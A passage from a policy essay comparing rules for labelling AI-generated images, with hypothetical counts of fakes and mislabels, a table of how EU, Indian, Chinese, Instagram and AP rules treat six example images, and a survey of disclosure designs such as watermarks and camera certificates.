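The broad rule is better for people who care about an image's origin. An unlabelled image has a 15% chance of being AI-made under the broad rule and a 29% chance under the narrow one. How much this difference matters depends on how seriously one takes the right to know an image's origin.

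The table assumes that both rules are equally easy to apply, which is unlikely. A machine can read a watermark, but a person has to judge whether a picture is presented as a record. If the narrow rule caught only 40% of the 30 fakes, it would label 12 and miss 18. The broad rule would catch six more but would label 162 illustrations as well. Hoaxers also remove marks more often than illustrators do. If only a third of fakes got labels, as in Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample of ordinary posts, 20 of the 30 would go unlabeled under either rule.

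The table also leaves out mistaken labels. If a platform mistakenly labeled 2% of the images outside each rule, the broad rule would put an AI label on 14 photographs and human drawings, and the share of labels on fakes would fall from 10% to 9%. Under the narrow rule, 19 of 37 labels would be mistakes, so only about half would be on fakes. If judging purport were hard enough to raise the error rate to 10%, that share would fall to 16%. The narrow rule's advantage would then be small, and its errors would be worse, because platforms would be labeling some genuine records as false.

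Some deceptive images are not made with AI. If 20 of the other 700 images were real photographs with false captions, either rule would leave 32 deceptive images unlabelled instead of 12. People also repost some illustrations as records of real events. If they did this with five of the 270, the broad rule would already have labelled about three of them, though a label in the caption might not survive the repost.

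Finally, the table counts labels rather than corrected beliefs. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels had modest effects on belief, and Interface cites research in which no corrective format effectively reduced the credibility of AI-made visual disinformation. If labels have little effect even on fakes, both rules achieve less than the table suggests.

The proportions would be very different on the day of a disaster. If 200 of the 300 AI images in a search for "flood" were presented as records, labelling every AI image would put two thirds of the labels on fakes. Dilution is mainly a problem in feeds where most AI images are harmless.

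### Six images under five sets of rules

The rules described so far treat the same pictures very differently. In the table below, a professional publisher posts six images that AI has made or altered:

- a cartoon, like the drawing of the lonely diner;
- a generic photorealistic scene, like the tired nurse;
- a fake flood in a real town;
- a photorealistic reconstruction of a collision, with the caption "reconstruction based on ten witness accounts";
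- a news photograph that an AI tool has sharpened;
- a photorealistic picture that mocks a real politician.

The entries for the EU, India, China and Instagram concern visible labels, while those for the Associated Press (AP) concern whether its journalists may send the picture out at all.

| Image | EU | India | China | Instagram | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | No label | No label | Label | Not required, but the app may add one | Only if it is itself the news |
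| Generic photorealistic scene | Probably a label | Unclear, as an exclusion for illustrative material may apply | Label | Label | Only if it is itself the news |
| Fake flood | Label | Label, and possibly a ban | Label | Label | No |
| Reconstruction with a caption | Label, unless the caption also discloses AI clearly | Label | Label | Label | Only if it is itself the news |
| Sharpened photograph | Depends on what the tool changed | Depends on whether the meaning changed | Unclear | Probably only if AI redrew the scene | No |
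| Satirical fake | Lighter label if evidently satirical | Label if it looks real | Label | Label if it looks real | Only if it is itself the news |

None of the five allows the fake flood to be published as an ordinary photograph. Three of the four labelling systems already require no label on the cartoon, so a lighter rule for openly illustrative images would mostly change practice in China. The five differ mainly on images that look like photographs but are not presented as ordinary news photographs.

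The caption on the reconstruction tells viewers more than a label would, but it makes little difference under these rules. It does not mention AI, so a publisher in the EU would still need to say that AI was used, and Instagram would also want its own label.

AP forbids sharpened photographs, while the EU and India may not even require a label on them. The Commission lists sharpening and filling in pixels "for enhanced clarity" among the edits that a tool need not mark, provided the meaning stays the same. India's rules exclude "enhancement" on a similar condition, according to ThePrint. But the enhanced frame of Alex Pretti's death changed what people thought they saw, and someone who has only the sharpened version of a photograph cannot tell whether sharpening changed what it seems to show. AP's ban means its editors do not have to make that judgment.

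The Commission counts altering a person's skin colour, or darkening a picture enough to change its message, as more than a standard edit. An AI version of *Time*'s O.J. Simpson cover would therefore need a machine-readable mark.

WITNESS asked India to exempt satire, but the exclusions in the final rules do not explicitly include it. An Indian cartoonist can avoid the label by drawing a politician, but a photorealistic image needs one unless the scene is too absurd to pass for real.

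### Ways to write the rule

Requiring the same label on every AI image removes the need to classify pictures and leaves no exemption to abuse. China's system comes closest to this, but after about ten months of enforcement Qian still found many unlabelled AI videos on major platforms. One official campaign dealt with 960,000 pieces of problematic content in two months, while the platform Rednote alone receives more than nine million posts a day. Qian suggests that regulators try to keep AI disinformation low enough to preserve public trust, instead of trying to catch everything. If that is the goal, looking for unlabelled cartoons wastes effort.

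A complete exemption would burden illustrators least, but its safety depends on how the drafter defines it. WITNESS's proposed exemption would cover pictures whose context is clear, which protects small publishers but doesn't help people who see the picture without that context. Limiting the exemption to pictures that look invented even without their captions would avoid this problem. However, photographers and artists who work in a realistic style would then have to label more than cartoonists, even when their intentions are the same.

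With a lighter label, the publisher still discloses the use of AI but does so less prominently. Vandendaele, for example, proposes footnotes for explanatory graphics. Barata Mir wants creative works generally to avoid prominent marks on the picture itself. A credit beside the dinner-table drawing would satisfy readers who care about artists' work without spoiling the drawing. For the nurse, a credit is too easy to lose. Publishers also lack detailed EU guidance on what flexible disclosure should look like, Garina notes.

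More specific wording would deal with Interface's complaint that harmless pictures and misleading ones get the same label. The EU's basic icon leaves room for it, as in Philip Lee's example of a video with the words "voices generated with" before the icon. A newspaper could label the collision "AI reconstruction from witness accounts", which would explain why the picture is there, as viewers are likely to wonder. But publishers choose the wording, and readers may not understand it, as probably happened with "photo illustration" in 1994. A hoaxer would not write "this flood did not happen", so a platform or fact-checker would have to add that kind of label.

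Another design treats where an image came from separately from what it appears to show. Tool makers put machine-readable marks on everything their tools generate, and people add visible labels only where a picture would otherwise mislead. The EU's rules have roughly this structure. Anyone who wants to check an image's origin can use the hidden marks, so a regulator can exempt a drawing from a visible label without concealing where it came from. The EU's Code of Practice also encourages tool makers to let users add a visible label from within the tool, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). A designer could then add the label while she still remembers what the picture is for.

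This design depends on marks that people can remove. The Cyberspace Administration of China's labelling measures, which one translation titles *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), forbid anyone to maliciously delete or forge a label or to supply tools for doing so. Qian nevertheless found sellers offering removal services on the shopping site Taobao. Barata Mir also notes that a mark is more useful if everyone can detect it, but completely open detection can make the mark less secure.

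A duty on platforms can fill part of the gap. The Commission notes that the Digital Services Act's provision on prominent markings covers deceptive images made with any tool, so a platform could mark a hand-edited fake as well as a generated one. But the Act leaves platforms some choice over which measures to use, and someone still has to recognise the fake.

The last option is to certify genuine camera records and leave illustrations alone. People who want viewers to believe a picture would do the certifying, and cartoonists would have nothing to declare. Suppose 200 of the feed's 700 non-AI images carried a camera certificate. Viewers would have good reason to believe a camera took those 200. The other 800 would include all 30 fakes and 500 ordinary photographs and human drawings, and viewers would have no help telling them apart.

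Certificates could also hurt people who have good reasons not to use them. WITNESS supports provenance records but insists that they must protect privacy, and it praises California's law for keeping personal information out of them. Someone filming police violence on an old phone, or with the record switched off for safety, would have a genuine video with no certificate. If viewers came to expect a certificate, they might dismiss the video along with the fakes.
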